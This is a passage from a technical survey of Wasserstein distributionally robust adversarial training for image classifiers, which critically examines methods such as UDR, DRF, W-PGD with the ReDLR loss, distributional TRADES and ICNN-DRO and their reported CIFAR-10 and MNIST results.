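3. The weights θ take a gradient step that lowers g on the perturbed images.

After the last attack step, the algorithm clips pixel values to the valid range but never projects the image back into the ball of radius ε, so only the pull limits the perturbation. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, its gradient is $\tilde x - x$, and a pull inside the radius replaces $\tilde x$ with $(1-\alpha\lambda)\tilde x + \alpha\lambda x$, a point slightly closer to the original. Outside the radius, the weight on $x$ grows from αλ to αλ/τ, which is λ/2 at the recommended τ.

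The second step is gradient descent on the dual objective. If the attack finds the exact maximizers, the derivative of the dual with respect to λ is ε minus their average transport cost. The step therefore lowers λ when the average is below ε, which allows larger perturbations in the next round, and raises λ when the average is above ε.

The implementation departs from this objective. An ℓ∞ cost has a nonzero gradient only at the pixel that has moved furthest, so each pull would correct a single pixel. Bui and colleagues accept this on MNIST, where they say few pixels affect the prediction. On CIFAR-10 they pull with the Euclidean cost but still measure the average for the λ update in ℓ∞. The attack and the multiplier then use different costs, so the loop does not optimize any single dual objective.

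The other departure is the sign function. On MNIST, the gradients of the cost were about 600 times larger than those of the loss, so a combined step would have dragged every image back to its starting point. Bui and colleagues therefore split the step into a push and a pull, and the algorithm pushes by the sign of the loss gradient. (A sentence in their text puts the sign on the cost gradient instead.)

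Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, which a Wasserstein adversary needs to divide its budget between examples. With half the squared distance as the cost, the exact adversary moves the two points in the example by 3/λ and 1/λ. The signed attack pushes each point by α at every step and pulls it back by the same fraction of its displacement, so the two points stay equally far from where they started. λ sets the same distance for both points, and the attack never compares the extra loss at one example with the extra loss at another.

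### Does the multiplier carry information between examples?

Bui and colleagues argue that the fixed λ of Sinha and colleagues makes that method fundamentally the same as PGD, because each attack uses only information about its own image. In UDR, λ responds to the average transport cost over the batch. If other images stay close to their originals, λ falls and the next attack can go further.

This understates what a fixed λ can do. In the earlier example with squared distance, λ = 1 already divided the budget optimally between the two points. Learning λ adds a way to match a chosen budget.

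Choosing the multiplier λ by hand can go wrong. When Bui and colleagues ran the fixed-λ method on CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 5 to 0.05 cut clean accuracy from 90.9% to 65.0%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% at λ = 5 to a peak of 45.2% at λ = 0.1, where clean accuracy was 71.6%. A rule that found a good λ automatically would be useful even if it carried little information between images.

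In the appendices, though, plots from a small synthetic problem show λ converging to zero from every starting value, more slowly when τ is smaller. Bui and colleagues explain that some perturbed examples lie outside the radius and others inside, but the average distance generally stays below ε, so the update keeps lowering λ. The objective requires λ ≥ 0, but the update as printed does not enforce this. A negative λ would push perturbed examples away from the original image instead of pulling them toward it. Bui and colleagues attribute λ's stability at zero to a very small learning rate.

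Once λ is zero, the attack on an image does not depend on the rest of the batch. While λ is still falling, information can pass between examples, but only as one number shared by all images. If the average cost is below ε in every batch, the only effect of that number is to lower λ. A preset schedule that gradually reduced λ might work just as well, but Bui and colleagues report no such comparison.

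Zero is not the optimal value of λ in theory either. At λ = 0, the exact maximizer is the highest-loss image in the pixel range, which is usually much further than ε from the original. The average transport cost would then exceed the budget, and the exact update would raise λ. In practice, λ can fall to zero only because the attack takes a few short steps and stops well before the maximum.

### The three-cluster problem

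To illustrate the benefit of a soft limit, Bui and colleagues trained a small network on points in the plane. Class A is a single cluster centred at (−2, 0) with 10% of the points. Class B has two clusters, one at (2, 0) with 50% and one at (6, 0) with 40%. Within each cluster, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5. Since class A is rare, the boundary with the best average robustness lies close to it, which gives up some robustness on class A to protect the large cluster at (2, 0).

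Both methods used a training radius of 1 and 20 steps of 0.1. Under a PGD attack of radius 2, UDR-PGD classified 82.6% of the test points correctly, compared with 74.5% for PGD training. The UDR boundary was also closer to class A. In plots of the attack on a barely trained network, UDR moved points near the boundary further than points in the distant cluster. A shared budget should produce this kind of division, but it is hard to get from the signed push, which gives every point the same step length unless its gradient is exactly zero.

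The test radius makes the comparison uneven. PGD training used perturbations no larger than 1, whereas UDR's 20 steps of 0.1 can move an example 2 units or more if λ is small, so UDR could train on perturbations as large as those in the test. The toy experiment lacks the natural control, PGD training at radius 2.

Accuracy is also a poor guide in this problem. A classifier that always answers B scores 90% at any radius, which beats both methods. If the boundary is a vertical line at position b, the robust accuracy at radius 2 is approximately

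$$0.9 - 0.4\,\Phi\big(b/\sqrt{0.5}\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This accuracy keeps rising as b moves left through class A and beyond. On this approximation, the two results correspond to boundaries at about −0.63 for UDR-PGD and −0.20 for PGD training. The 8-point gap is then the effect of moving the boundary by less than half a unit toward the rare class, which a larger training radius might also have done.

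### How far the perturbations go on CIFAR-10

Bui and colleagues measured the perturbations each attack produced on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The second column below gives their L1 measure, which is evidently an average over pixels.

| Attack | Mean change per pixel | Mean ℓ∞ size | Pixels within 0.9ε | Pixels within ε | Pixels within 1.1ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0270 | 0.031 | 19.7% | 100% | 100% |
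| UDR-PGD, start of training | 0.0278 | 0.031 | 18.9% | 100% | 100% |
| UDR-PGD, epoch 200 | 0.0301 | 0.034 | 19.5% | 22.1% | 100% |

By the end of training, 77.9% of pixels had moved beyond ε, but none beyond 1.1ε. Bui and colleagues say the soft limit helps the attack reach better local maxima of the loss.

The attack appears to have perturbed almost all images by similar amounts, rather than dividing a shared budget unequally among them. No pixel moved by more than 1.1ε, or about 0.0345, so a mean ℓ∞ size of 0.034 requires nearly every image to have been perturbed almost that far. Allowing for rounding, the attack could have left at most about 3% of the images unchanged. It therefore behaved much like PGD with a radius about 8% larger than ε. Bui and colleagues tested PGD training at larger radii, and those controls belong with the benchmark results.

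The measurements are also hard to reconcile with λ = 0. Without a pull toward the original, an attack that starts up to 8/255 away and takes 10 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by 28/255, or 3.5ε. Many pixels would reverse direction along the way, but nothing in the printed algorithm would keep every pixel within 1.1ε.

The update rule creates a second conflict. At a distance of 0.034 and the recommended τ, the smoothed cost is about 0.2, roughly six times the budget. If the update used the ℓ∞ distance, as the appendix states, λ should have been rising at epoch 200 instead of staying at zero. An update based on the mean change per pixel would lower λ, because that mean, 0.0301, is below ε. This would explain why λ fell, but not what kept the perturbations from growing once λ reached zero.

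The multiplier λ may have reached zero in the synthetic problem, which is the source of the plots, but not on CIFAR-10. If the attack repeatedly pushes a pixel outward by 2/255 and each pull then removes a fraction λ/2 of its displacement, the pixel settles at a displacement of (4/λ − 2)/255. This is 0.034 when λ is about 0.37, so a moderate positive multiplier could produce perturbations of the reported size. Alternatively, the code may have contained a hard limit that the printed algorithm omits. At the start of training, UDR's pixels cluster just inside ε and none cross it, as they would under a projection. The later figures would fit a projection whose radius had grown slightly.

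Later work repeats the algorithm without resolving the conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the UDR attack inside their own method and print it with the same pull, the same λ update and no projection. In their experiments and in those of Bui and colleagues, UDR-PGD stays within about one percentage point of PGD training in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training on perturbations of several times the radius would probably have lowered accuracy by much more, so something was keeping the perturbations small. The published descriptions don't settle what it was, but the answer should be in the code repository that Bui and colleagues link to.

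### The effect of τ

Bui and colleagues varied τ on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under PGD. Very small values hardly improved robustness over PGD training, as expected, because the smoothed cost is then close to the cap. Very large values reduced clean accuracy, to 68.7% at τ = 1, compared with 86.4% for UDR-PGD in their main results. They recommend setting τ to twice the step size, which makes the cost much closer to the hard limit than to the ordinary distance.

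At τ = 1, the cost is the plain distance used in the uncapped Wasserstein problem. This setting is the closest to the original theory, but it worked poorly for training. Useful values of τ modestly soften the perturbation limit that PGD training already has.

The sensitivity to τ is further evidence that λ stays positive for a substantial part of training. Both the pull and its dependence on τ contain λ as a factor, so changing τ would not affect the attack when λ = 0. The influence of τ must come from the period before λ reaches zero, which lasts longer when τ is small.

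### Extension to smoothed classifiers

Wang, Zhou and Liu, in *DRF* (2024), apply the same idea to randomized smoothing, a method that gives provable robustness instead of robustness against particular attacks. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the class that the underlying network chooses most often. If the network picks the correct class with probability p under this noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

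$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with R at least r. Measuring it involves no attack, so a weak attack can't inflate it. The probability p is estimated here from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the procedure allows a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate.

DRF modifies two existing training methods. SmoothAdv runs adversarial training on the noise-averaged prediction, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean ball, and Consistency adds terms that make predictions agree across different noise samples. DRF replaces the ball with a penalty:

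$$\min_{\theta,\,\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[L_\theta(x',y,\delta)] - \lambda\|x'-x\|_2\big\}\Big]\Big\},$$

where δ is the Gaussian noise and $L_\theta$ is the loss of the method being modified. The losses depend only on the moved image, so DRF doesn't need the second, fixed copy that UDR adds. The λ update is the same as in UDR, with the Euclidean distance as the cost, and there is again no projection.

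The transport cost is the plain distance, which corresponds to τ = 1 in UDR. Wang, Zhou and Liu justify dropping the hard limit by noting that randomized smoothing isn't tied to any one attack radius. Their attack follows the loss gradient, not only its sign, so it can move an image further where the loss is steep than where it is flat. In this respect DRF is closer to the Wasserstein adversary than UDR is.

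On MNIST with σ = 1, the results were as follows. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 1.620 | 96.3% | 79.8% | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.776 | 95.7% | 80.8% | 43.2% | 12.0% |
| SmoothAdv with DRF | 1.788 | 95.6% | 80.7% | 44.1% | 13.8% |
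| Consistency | 1.818 | 94.2% | 79.0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Consistency with DRF | 1.824 | 94.1% | 78.9% | 45.7% | 20.0% |

DRF raised the average certified radius for both methods at all three noise levels, but by at most 0.7%. The largest gains in certified accuracy were about 2 points, for SmoothAdv at large radii. Wang, Zhou and Liu also point to the much larger improvement over training with Gaussian noise alone and attribute it to global information carried by λ. Most of that improvement comes from the methods that DRF modifies. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv accounts for 0.156 of the 0.168 increase in average radius, and DRF for the remaining 0.012.

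They argue for learning λ because a fixed value may not suit a diverse set of images, but at any moment a learned λ is also a single value for every image. Their sensitivity tests, on SmoothAdv with DRF, suggest that the starting value matters more than the learning. Raising the starting value from 0.1 to 4 increased clean accuracy and lowered both the average certified radius and certified accuracy at large radii. Raising the learning rate of λ from 0.001 to 0.02 had little effect. If training quickly moved λ to the right value, the starting value should hardly matter. In these experiments, λ behaves largely like an ordinary hyperparameter that trades clean accuracy against robustness, as the fixed multiplier of Sinha and colleagues does.

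## Limiting the average perturbation instead of each one

UDR softens the limit on each perturbation, but its attack still moves nearly every CIFAR-10 image by about the same amount. Limiting only the average perturbation lets the adversary move some images much further than others. Bai, Jiang and colleagues built an attack with this kind of limit in 2023, and Bai, He and colleagues trained networks against it in 2025. Networks from RobustBench are much less accurate under the average limit than under the usual limit on each image, and fine-tuning seems to recover part of the difference. However, tests with a stronger attack have since shown that the accuracies measured for some of these networks were far too high.

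### A shared mean-square budget

In the coupling form of the Wasserstein objective, p = 2 limits the mean square of the perturbation sizes:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|x'-x\|_\infty^2\big] \le \delta^2.$$

This is the Wasserstein problem with squared distance as the transport cost and a budget of ρ = δ². The adversary can move every image by up to δ, so it can do everything the pointwise adversary of PGD training can do with radius δ. It can also leave most images unchanged and move one in a hundred by 10δ. With a limit of δ on the average unsquared distance (p = 1), it could move those images by 100δ, so squaring the distance reduces how far the adversary can move a small fraction of the images.

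In the two-point example, the loss rises by 3 per unit of distance at one point and by 1 at the other. With δ = 1, the adversary chooses moves a and b to maximize (3a + b)/2, subject to (a² + b²)/2 ≤ 1. The best moves are proportional to the slopes, a = 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 and b = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so the steeper point accounts for 90% of the total squared distance. The worst average loss is √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2 when each point has its own limit.

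### The first-order formula

A neural network's loss isn't linear, so the best division of the budget has no simple exact formula. Bai, Jiang and colleagues approximate it for a small budget δ. Let g be the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image, and let V(δ) be the worst average loss within that budget. The derivation has two steps.

1. Suppose an image may move by t in ℓ∞ distance. To first order, the loss rises most if every pixel moves by t in the direction of its gradient's sign. The increase is $t\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.
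2. The adversary now chooses a size t for each image, with a mean square of at most δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[t\,\|g\|_1\big] \le \big(\mathbb{E}[t^2]\big)^{1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1^2\big)^{1/2} \le \delta\,\Upsilon, \qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1^2\big)^{1/2}.$$

Both inequalities become equalities when t is proportional to $\|g\|_1$ and uses the whole budget. The result is

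$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + o(\delta), \qquad x' = x + \delta\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

where o(δ) is an error that shrinks faster than δ. In the two-point example the loss is linear, so the error is zero, and slopes of 3 and 1 give Υ = √5.

For other values of p above 1, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1,

$$\Upsilon = \big(\mathbb{E}\|g\|_1^q\big)^{1/q}, \qquad t = \delta\,\big(\|g\|_1/\Upsilon\big)^{q-1}.$$

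When p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every image moves by δ and x′ = x + δ sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2015. Repeating it with smaller steps and a projection gives PGD.

The formula requires p > 1. When the limit is on the plain average (p = 1), the adversary can move a fraction δ/D of the mass a fixed distance D, however small δ is. The resulting gain is proportional to δ and can't be calculated from the gradient at the original image. With p = 2, at most a fraction δ²/D² can move a distance D, so the gain from long moves is of order δ² and becomes negligible next to δΥ as δ shrinks.

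Υ plays the same role as the learned multiplier in UDR. With a multiplier λ on squared distance, the adversary chooses the perturbation size $t$ for each image to maximize $t\|g\|_1 - \lambda t^2$, which gives $t = \|g\|_1/(2\lambda)$. This matches the formula when λ = Υ/(2δ). Bai, He and colleagues object to training with a fixed λ because it may be optimal for some budget but not necessarily for the chosen one. Computing Υ from the gradients avoids this problem, at least to first order. Unlike UDR's signed push, the attack also gives more of the perturbation budget to images with larger gradients.

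The approximation is poor at the usual radius. For pointwise attacks with δ = 8/255, Bai, Jiang and colleagues found that the loss was no longer close to linear for most networks, and that the formula underestimated the worst-case loss. A practical attack therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### W-PGD and the ReDLR loss

Their multi-step attack is Wasserstein PGD, or W-PGD:

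$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_\delta\Big(x + \alpha\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\Big).$$

The projection scales all displacements in the dataset by the same factor to bring their root mean square back to δ. In principle, it should first find the matching between original and perturbed images that has the smallest root mean square distance, but Bai, Jiang and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbation because computing the matching is too slow. For TRADES, this pairing gives the right constraint, since the loss compares each perturbed image with its own original.

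The choice of loss matters more here than in a pointwise attack. When each image has its own limit, a perturbation wasted on one image takes nothing from the others. With a shared budget it does. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image has crossed the decision boundary, so an attack that maximizes it spends budget on images that the network already gets wrong. The difference of logits ratio (DLR), the scale-free loss in AutoAttack, has the same fault. Bai, Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a rectified version, ReDLR. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, then

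$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y) = -\,\frac{\max\big\{0,\; z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k\big\}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For a correctly classified image, the loss is the negative of the correct class's margin over the runner-up, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Once the image is misclassified, the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the attack stops changing the image.

The table gives average accuracies for RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10.

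| Attack | Limit | ℓ∞, δ = 8/255 | ℓ2, δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Each image | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD, cross-entropy | Mean square | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD, DLR | Mean square | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD, ReDLR | Mean square | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The mean-square adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, so true accuracy can't be higher under the mean-square limit. Where W-PGD leaves accuracy higher than AutoAttack does, it has failed to find the worst-case perturbations. Only ReDLR shows a large drop in accuracy, of 12 to 14 points. Bai, Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier papers had used Wasserstein adversaries to motivate their training methods but tested the networks with pointwise attacks.

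### Distributional TRADES

Bai, He and colleagues replace the pointwise adversary in TRADES with the mean-square one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \beta \sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2(P,\delta)} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\tilde L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ denotes the network's logits. The attack maximizes ReDLR, but the weight update takes both L and L̃ to be cross-entropy. ReDLR would be a bad training loss because it is flat on misclassified images, so the network would learn nothing from them. Cross-entropy would be a bad attack loss because it wastes the budget. The usual TRADES term also causes trouble in the first-order formula: its gradient is zero at x′ = x, which would make Υ zero. ReDLR generally has a nonzero gradient there. (Its definition calls for a label where the objective supplies the clean output, so the label is presumably the class predicted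 for the clean image.)

As with MART, the attack maximizes one loss and training minimizes another, so the algorithm doesn't solve the worst-case problem for either.

The shared budget also makes training in batches awkward, because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the weights do. Before each batch, the algorithm estimates Υ from a random 10% of the training images. It then gives the batch B its own budget,

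$$\delta_B = \delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity computed on the batch. A batch with steep gradients gets a larger budget. If the weights stayed fixed, the mean of $\Upsilon_B^2$ over equal-sized batches would be Υ², so the mean of $\delta_B^2$ would be δ² and the total budget would be right. With 40,000 training images, each estimate takes about 4,000 gradient computations, on top of the 10,000 or so for a 20-step attack on a batch of 512.

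The batch version is weaker than the full attack, by an amount that depends on the network. In one comparison, the original TRADES network kept 70.6% accuracy under the pointwise attack, 64.0% under the batch version and 57.6% under full W-PGD, so the batch version achieved only about half of the full attack's additional reduction in accuracy. On a network trained with 20 million synthetic images, the batch version and the full attack were almost equally strong.

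### Fine-tuning five networks

Training from scratch would take a lot of compute, so Bai, He and colleagues fine-tuned five robust networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs, with δ = 8/255 and β = 6. They either randomized the last layer and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. They tried eight configurations for each network, and the table shows the best one. Networks are labelled by the first author's name on RobustBench, except for the TRADES network.

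| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean accuracy | Pointwise accuracy | Distributional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen | None | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal | External images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
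| Z. Wang | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Distributional accuracy rose for all five networks, by 1.2 to 9.7 points, but all five lost some clean accuracy. Pointwise accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. It probably fell because fine-tuning used only original CIFAR-10 images, which moved those three networks away from what they had learned from much larger datasets.

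Bai, He and colleagues don't report an important control, a run in which the same networks received the same noise and extra epochs with ordinary TRADES, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the average limit. Pointwise accuracy rose for the first two networks, which is a reason for doubt because the new objective doesn't target pointwise attacks specifically. A fresh learning rate, 20 more epochs and a choice of the best epoch might have helped these networks under any robust loss.

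The choice of attacks is another weakness. The pointwise test used 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, the distributional test used 20 steps of W-PGD with ReDLR, and neither used AutoAttack. The distributional test was essentially the same attack used in training, so the networks may have become more robust to W-PGD without becoming equally robust to other attacks with the same budget.

### Cross-entropy and classification error

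In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (October 2025) examined the gap between the loss in a Wasserstein objective and the error rate that people care about. They proved that the worst-case loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as the robust error rate only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error itself, plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't have this form, and any loss that does is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it.

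With ten classes, a classifier that is always wrong can have a much lower cross-entropy than one that is always right. Suppose that everywhere near the data, one classifier gives the correct class slightly more than a tenth of the probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Its predictions are always right, and its cross-entropy is about log 10 ≈ 2.30. A second classifier gives almost half the probability to the correct class and slightly more than half to a wrong one, so it is always wrong, with a cross-entropy of about log 2 ≈ 0.69. No small perturbation changes either result, so the robust objective is also lower for the second classifier.

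Le and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every positive budget and every p from 1 to ∞, so limiting the average perturbation is not the cause. The disagreement seems less dramatic in trained networks. When they compared a reference CIFAR-10 network with eight others, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference at p = 1, 2 and ∞.

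The mismatch also affects the attack. To cause as many errors as possible, an adversary needs to know how far each image is from the nearest image that the network misclassifies. With p = 2, causing an error at distance r uses r² of the adversary's budget, so the adversary should start with the images closest to an error. Suppose four images are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 units from an error, and δ = 1. A pointwise adversary can reach errors for the first two. The mean-square adversary has a total budget of 4. The first three images use 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move one eighteenth of the last image's mass to an error. An adversary that maximizes cross-entropy might instead use part of the budget to push the first image far past the boundary. ReDLR prevents that, but W-PGD can still use budget on the fourth image without reaching an error.

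The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) first looks for a misclassified point near each image by moving toward the most likely wrong classes, then bisecting to get close to the boundary. A linear program then determines how much of each image's mass to move to maximize the error rate within the total budget.

WDA reduced accuracy much more than W-PGD did. At p = 2 and δ = 8/255, the Z. Wang network in the fine-tuning table had 52.3% accuracy under W-PGD and 34.7% under WDA, while the Cui network had 51.0% and 35.2%. Much of this difference came from allocating the budget better. When Le and colleagues kept W-PGD as the search method but ran it at both the normal budget and four times that budget, then added bisection and the linear program, the accuracy of both networks fell to about 39%.

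The accuracies of these two networks before fine-tuning were therefore about 16 to 18 points too high, while fine-tuning raised distributional accuracy by at most 9.7 points for any network. The fine-tuned networks might keep their lead under the stronger attack, but Le and colleagues did not test this, so it is not yet known whether fine-tuning made the networks more robust or only more resistant to W-PGD.

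### Modelling the adversary as a transport map

A separate line of work tries to improve the search itself. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, describe the adversary as a map T that sends every image to its perturbed version. The map maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f_\theta(T(x)) - \lambda\|T(x)-x\|_2^2\big].$$

This is the penalized problem of Sinha and colleagues, with a fixed λ. But λ is now small enough to allow a strong adversary, so the objective at each image can have many peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at a low one.

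The best map is cyclically monotone, meaning that no reassignment of destinations among the images can reduce the total squared distance. Otherwise, the adversary could reassign them and produce the same moved distribution with a smaller total. Running gradient ascent separately on each image can violate this property. In one example, two points at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) climb to different peaks, and swapping their destinations cuts the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0.

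The argument assumes that a swap leaves the loss unchanged. For labelled images, this generally holds only when the swapped images belong to the same class. For TRADES it doesn't hold even then, because the loss also depends on the original image from which each perturbed image was made. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that their methods can be combined with regularized training such as TRADES, but this argument would not justify combining them.

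Two proposed algorithms are multi-start particle ascent (MPA) and ICNN-DRO. MPA alternates gradient ascent with a reassignment step, in which each image can take the destination of another image in the batch if that gives a better value. ICNN-DRO trains a second neural network to produce the perturbations. This network represents a convex function whose gradient is the map, so the map is guaranteed to be cyclically monotone.

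The experiments evaluated the methods on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations of radius 0.5. The attacks limited the perturbation of each image separately, although training did not.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Separate gradient ascents with a penalty | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Neural-network map without the convexity constraint | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
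| MPA | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

ICNN-DRO beat PGD training by 7.5 points under AutoAttack and was more accurate on clean images, but it took about six times as long to train. Both new methods did better on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions, averaging about 83% accuracy against 80% for PGD training.

Cyclical monotonicity may not explain the gain. If no image moves further than 0.5 and all images are at least 1 unit apart, reassigning destinations can't shorten the transport. Two CIFAR-10 images less than 1 unit apart differ by a root mean square of under 5 intensity levels out of 255, so they are practically duplicates. Reassignment can therefore matter only if training moves images much further than the test radius, in which case the larger perturbations might explain part of the gain. The measured reduction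 in mean squared distance from reassigning the perturbations from PGD training was also only about 0.0008, whereas a single move of 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.25.

The comparison with an unconstrained network map is better evidence for the convex design, which scored more than 13 points higher under AutoAttack. But ICNN-DRO also adapts its step size and starts close to the map that leaves every image unchanged, so the convexity constraint may not account for the whole difference.

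All of these accuracies are low for the task. In the tables of Bai, Jiang and colleagues, every network built for ℓ2 robustness has at least 66% pointwise accuracy at the same radius. One from 2019 reaches 69.2%, 19 points above the PGD training baseline, with nearly the same clean accuracy (90.8%). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they weren't trying to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline, and differences in architecture or training may explain the gap. Still, an improvement over a weak baseline might shrink or disappear against a well-tuned one.

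## Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

A Wasserstein adversary usually sends each training image to one perturbed image, and sometimes splits it between two. Entropic regularization makes the adversary spread each image over a distribution of perturbations, with more weight on those that raise the loss most. The inner maximum then becomes an average with an explicit formula, and a temperature η determines how close this average comes to the maximum. For images, η has to be far smaller than one would expect from low-dimensional examples. Estimates from random perturbations are badly wrong at such low temperatures.

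### The log-exponential formula

Take one labelled image (x, y) and let ν be the uniform distribution on its ball $B_\epsilon(x)$. The usual adversary picks the point x′ in the ball with the highest risk g(x′, x, y), shortened here to g(x′). Now let the adversary pick a distribution q on the ball instead, and charge it for making q differ from ν:

$$\sup_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[g] - \eta\, KL(q\,\|\,\nu)\big\}.$$

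The KL divergence has an integral over the ball where the earlier definition had a sum over classes. Without the charge, the best q would put all its mass on the worst point. With the charge, the best q has the density

$$q^*(x') = \frac{e^{g(x')/\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{g/\eta}\big],$$

relative to ν. To check this, solve for g, which gives g = η log q\* + η log Z, and substitute:

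$$\mathbb{E}_q[g] - \eta\,KL(q\,\|\,\nu) = \eta \log Z - \eta\, KL(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last KL term is zero at q = q\* and positive everywhere else, so

$$\sup_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[g] - \eta\, KL(q\,\|\,\nu)\big\} = \eta \log \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{g/\eta}\big].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan identity. The right-hand side is a softened maximum that lies between the average of g over the ball and the maximum of g, and it decreases as η increases.

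For large η, the softened maximum is approximately $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] + \mathrm{Var}_\nu(g)/(2\eta)$, so in the limit η → ∞ the adversary only adds uniform random noise.

For the limit η → 0, let A be the part of the ball where g is within δ of its maximum, and let v be the share of the ball's volume that A occupies. An adversary that spreads the image evenly over A gets an average loss of at least max g − δ and pays a charge of η log(1/v). Therefore

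$$\max g - \delta - \eta \log(1/v) \;\le\; \eta \log \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{g/\eta}\big] \;\le\; \max g.$$

If g is continuous, v is positive for every δ > 0, so the penalty vanishes as η → 0 and the value approaches the worst case. But v can be extremely small when the ball has thousands of dimensions, and η then has to be correspondingly small.

### PGD training and TRADES at a given temperature

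For PGD training, g is −log p_y(x′), and the softened loss is

$$\eta \log \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[p_y(x')^{-1/\eta}\big].$$

At η = 1 this is minus the logarithm of the harmonic mean of p_y over the ball. As η → 0 it approaches −log of the lowest p_y in the ball, which is the PGD training loss. As η → ∞ it approaches the average cross-entropy on noisy images.

For TRADES, the softened loss is

$$CE(p(x), y) + \eta \log \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\exp\big(\beta\, KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))/\eta\big)\Big].$$

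The limit η → 0 gives the TRADES loss, and η → ∞ gives the clean cross-entropy plus β times the average KL divergence under random noise. Because β multiplies the divergence inside the exponential, a temperature of η on the whole loss acts like a temperature of η/β on the divergence. With β = 6, the adversary's effective temperature is η/6.

UDR-MART replaces β with the weight β(1 − p_y(x)), which differs between images. The softened adversary therefore concentrates on the worst perturbations when the model misclassifies an image, and chooses perturbations almost at random when the model classifies the image correctly and confidently. In the unregularized problem, a positive weight does not change which perturbation is worst.

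*Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) replaces the inner maximum with the expected loss under a density of this exponential form. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) derives the log-exponential formula for classifiers with randomly drawn parameters. The first objective, the expected loss under q\*, exceeds the second, the softened maximum, by the adversary's penalty η KL(q\*‖ν).

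### From two points to 3,072 pixels

In the two-point example with a cap of 1, the losses are 3x′ and x′ on the interval from −1 to 1. For a loss ax′, the average of $e^{ax'/\eta}$ over the interval is sinh(a/η)/(a/η), so the softened maximum is η log[sinh(a/η)/(a/η)].

| η | Softened loss, steep point | Softened loss, shallow point | Average softened loss | Average expected loss under q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
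| 1 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
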